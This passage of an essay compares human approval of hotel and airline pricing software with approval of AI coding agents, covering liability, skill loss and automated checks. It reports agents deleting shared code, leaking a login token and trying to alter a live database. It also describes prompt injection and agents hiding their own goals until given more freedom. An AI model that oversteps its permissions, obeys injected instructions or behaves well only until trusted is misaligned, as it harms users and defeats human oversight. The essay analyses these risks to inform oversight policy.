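A company can easily keep a right of approval, even if nobody has time to use it. Garcia and colleagues suggest that firms use recommendations where full automation might earn more partly because of blame. The person who makes the final decision usually takes responsibility for mistakes, while the designer of the software largely escapes liability. The right to refuse a price also helped the Las Vegas hotels in court. They kept formal authority over prices, though the software may have gained much of the real authority.

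Managers may also like being able to override the algorithm, but many people will delegate pricing without that option. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants could let an algorithm set their prices, and only some could override it afterwards. Adoption was at least 45% in every version. If hotel managers are similar, the override may remain more for its legal value than because they insist on it.

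Companies that use agents may keep approval for the same reason, particularly where the law requires human oversight. Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. It has a commercial interest in this view, because its products are more attractive if they wait for approval less often. But the hotel managers who accepted hundreds of prices in a day are evidence for its argument.

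How long approval in name only lasts will depend on what courts and regulators count as control. Aghion and Tirole describe a view, increasingly popular among legal specialists in the 1990s, that liability should take real authority into account. A parent company with few subsidiaries would bear more responsibility for each than one with many. Applied to agents, this view would make someone who approves ten actions a day more responsible for each than someone who clicks through a thousand. The Third Circuit took a step in this direction when it considered how often hotels used their right to override. If other courts follow, approval in name only will lose much of its value.

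The prediction would be wrong if, year after year, reviewers at companies legally required to have human approval caught most of the errors their employers planted as a test. Bainbridge warns that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators stop trusting it. A company could reduce this risk by planting few errors and telling reviewers afterwards which ones were planted.

### Influence through the inputs

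People who are responsible for a result but no longer approve it tend to use whatever control they have left. Airline analysts who could not change the pricing rule inflated the forecasts it used. Hortaçsu and colleagues call this a "kludge", a patch that compensates for a design flaw without removing it. Wittman notes in *Demand change detection in airline revenue management* that analysts often spend a significant part of their time finding and correcting forecast errors.

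Users of agents can write instructions and revise plans. In auto mode, they can also list the code repositories, cloud storage and web domains that the automated check should trust. One entry on that list can affect thousands of later actions. For example, if the check keeps blocking uploads to one storage folder, an irritated user might mark the company's entire cloud account as trusted. The uploads would then work, but the check might also let the agent copy customer records into a folder that outsiders can read. Changing an airline's forecast can have similar side effects.

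These interventions can be valuable. *Decision biases in revenue management revisited* (2022) reports that analysts working with software could outperform software alone in both the US Airways experiment and a later study of forecast adjustments at a US airline. But vendors are automating the inputs too. Amadeus took over some of the forecast corrections that analysts had made by hand during the pandemic, and Wittman discusses adding a detector to airline systems that would alert analysts to sudden shifts in demand.

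Claude Code's users already reject many of its plans, which fits the prediction but doesn't show that they do so because they approve fewer actions. A better test would follow the same users over time. If they wrote shorter instructions and changed fewer plans and settings as they approved fewer actions, that would count against the prediction, although the instructions may also get shorter because better models need less instruction.

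### The cost of going back

Suppose ten programmers use agents that take a total of 10,000 actions a day. If each approval takes ten seconds, each programmer would spend about 2.8 hours a day approving actions. If the company halved the team but kept the agents' workload the same, each of the remaining five would spend about 5.6 hours. The agents would also have to wait for these approvals. Hotel companies that gave each manager a dozen properties face a similar problem.

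The company could still require approval for selected actions. If 0.8% of the actions are irreversible, the five programmers would have 80 to approve each day, which would take 16 minutes per person at a minute each. Staff cuts therefore make it much harder to bring back approval of every action than approval of just the most dangerous ones.

A smaller team may also have lost the skill to judge what it approves. Bainbridge explains that people need to practise a skill to keep it, and that they learn how a process behaves only by controlling it and seeing the results. She reports a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Operators also needed to know the plant's current state, so some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over.

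Automation thus gives people less practice but leaves them the hardest cases, because they usually have to take over after something has gone wrong. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most investment in training. She suggests letting operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator. A software company could similarly have programmers write and debug some code without an agent. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* finds that after three decades technology had become faster and more reliable, but these problems persisted in the fields it reviewed.

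The pricing history is better evidence of the cost of restoring staff than of the loss of skill. Agents are too new to provide much evidence on either. The prediction would look too pessimistic if a company that had cut its programmers restored careful approval of every action within weeks of a serious accident, without hiring.

### Where the comparison fails

A price is a single number, so a manager can set a minimum and maximum that rule out the worst mistakes. Some limits on agents, such as a spending cap, are almost as simple, but no pair of numbers can define an acceptable reply to an angry customer. Agents can also make mistakes that do far more damage than a mispriced room. Anthropic's internal log includes cases in which an agent deleted shared versions of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token, and tried to alter a live database. Limits may therefore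 replace approval less successfully for agents than they did for prices.

Hotels and airlines also have a common measure of success in revenue, which lets a company compare groups of flights or hotels, though it doesn't show whether a particular override was right. Programmers can run tests on an agent's code, but Anthropic points out that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take as much expertise as doing it. This could keep approval in place longer, because people would be slower to trust the agent, but it could also mean that people approve work they can't judge. Bainbridge noted the same difficulty in industrial plants. If a company uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the task, it can't expect a person to judge each of the computer's decisions.

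Another difference is that someone may try to make an agent fail. A web page or document can contain hidden instructions that make the agent act against its user, an attack called prompt injection. Pricing software can receive bad data, but few people try to plant a false demand forecast in a hotel's system. The calculation for a long run without errors assumes that errors are accidents, about as likely tomorrow as they were yesterday. An attacker, however, can wait until an agent has a good record and permission to do something valuable. Anthropic also lists agents that pursue goals of their own as a possible danger, though it said when it introduced auto mode that it did not see this in practice. A clean record would also be poor evidence against that danger if such an agent behaved well until it had more freedom.

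Human approval could disappear faster for agents than it did for prices, partly because a second system can review an agent's actions in context, as the automated check in Claude Code does. Hotels seldom had an equivalent for price recommendations. The check costs little to run and isn't subject to fatigue, but it can miss the same problems the agent misses, particularly if the same company built both models.

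### Judges and parole boards

Pricing is also a selected case. Someone who studies an industry because automation succeeded there will find that people gave up approval. In bail and parole, by contrast, software can estimate the risk that a person will commit another crime, but a judge or parole board still decides. Garcia and colleagues mention both among the areas where algorithms advise people.

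The first prediction helps explain why approval lasted there. A judge has far fewer cases than an airline has fares, and each matters much more. If a hearing cost $100, 2% of the software's recommendations were wrong and the judge corrected half of those errors, hearings would be worth their cost if an error cost more than $10,000. Months of needless detention, or a violent crime by someone the court released, could easily cost more than that. Errors are also hard to count, since nobody learns what a detained person would have done if released. The law makes a person responsible for the decision, and according to Bainbridge, the public will not accept some high-risk systems without a human component.

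Courts have kept human decisions even though those decisions are not always good. Garcia and colleagues cite studies in which irrelevant factors, such as the temperature outside or the results of a judge's hometown football team, affected judges' decisions. A parole board can also avoid a hard choice by keeping the prisoner locked up, much as a busy hotel manager leaves the old price in place. An agent that needs approval creates a similar default, because its work stops until someone answers.

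Bail and parole are also a hand-picked case, and courts never faced anything like the number of decisions that overwhelmed American's analysts. Still, the contrast with pricing suggests that human approval will last longer for agents that help decide on loans, jobs or medical treatment than for those that edit code. A proper test would choose several fields before looking at what happened to approval in each, then compare the number of decisions, the size of the losses and the legal rules.
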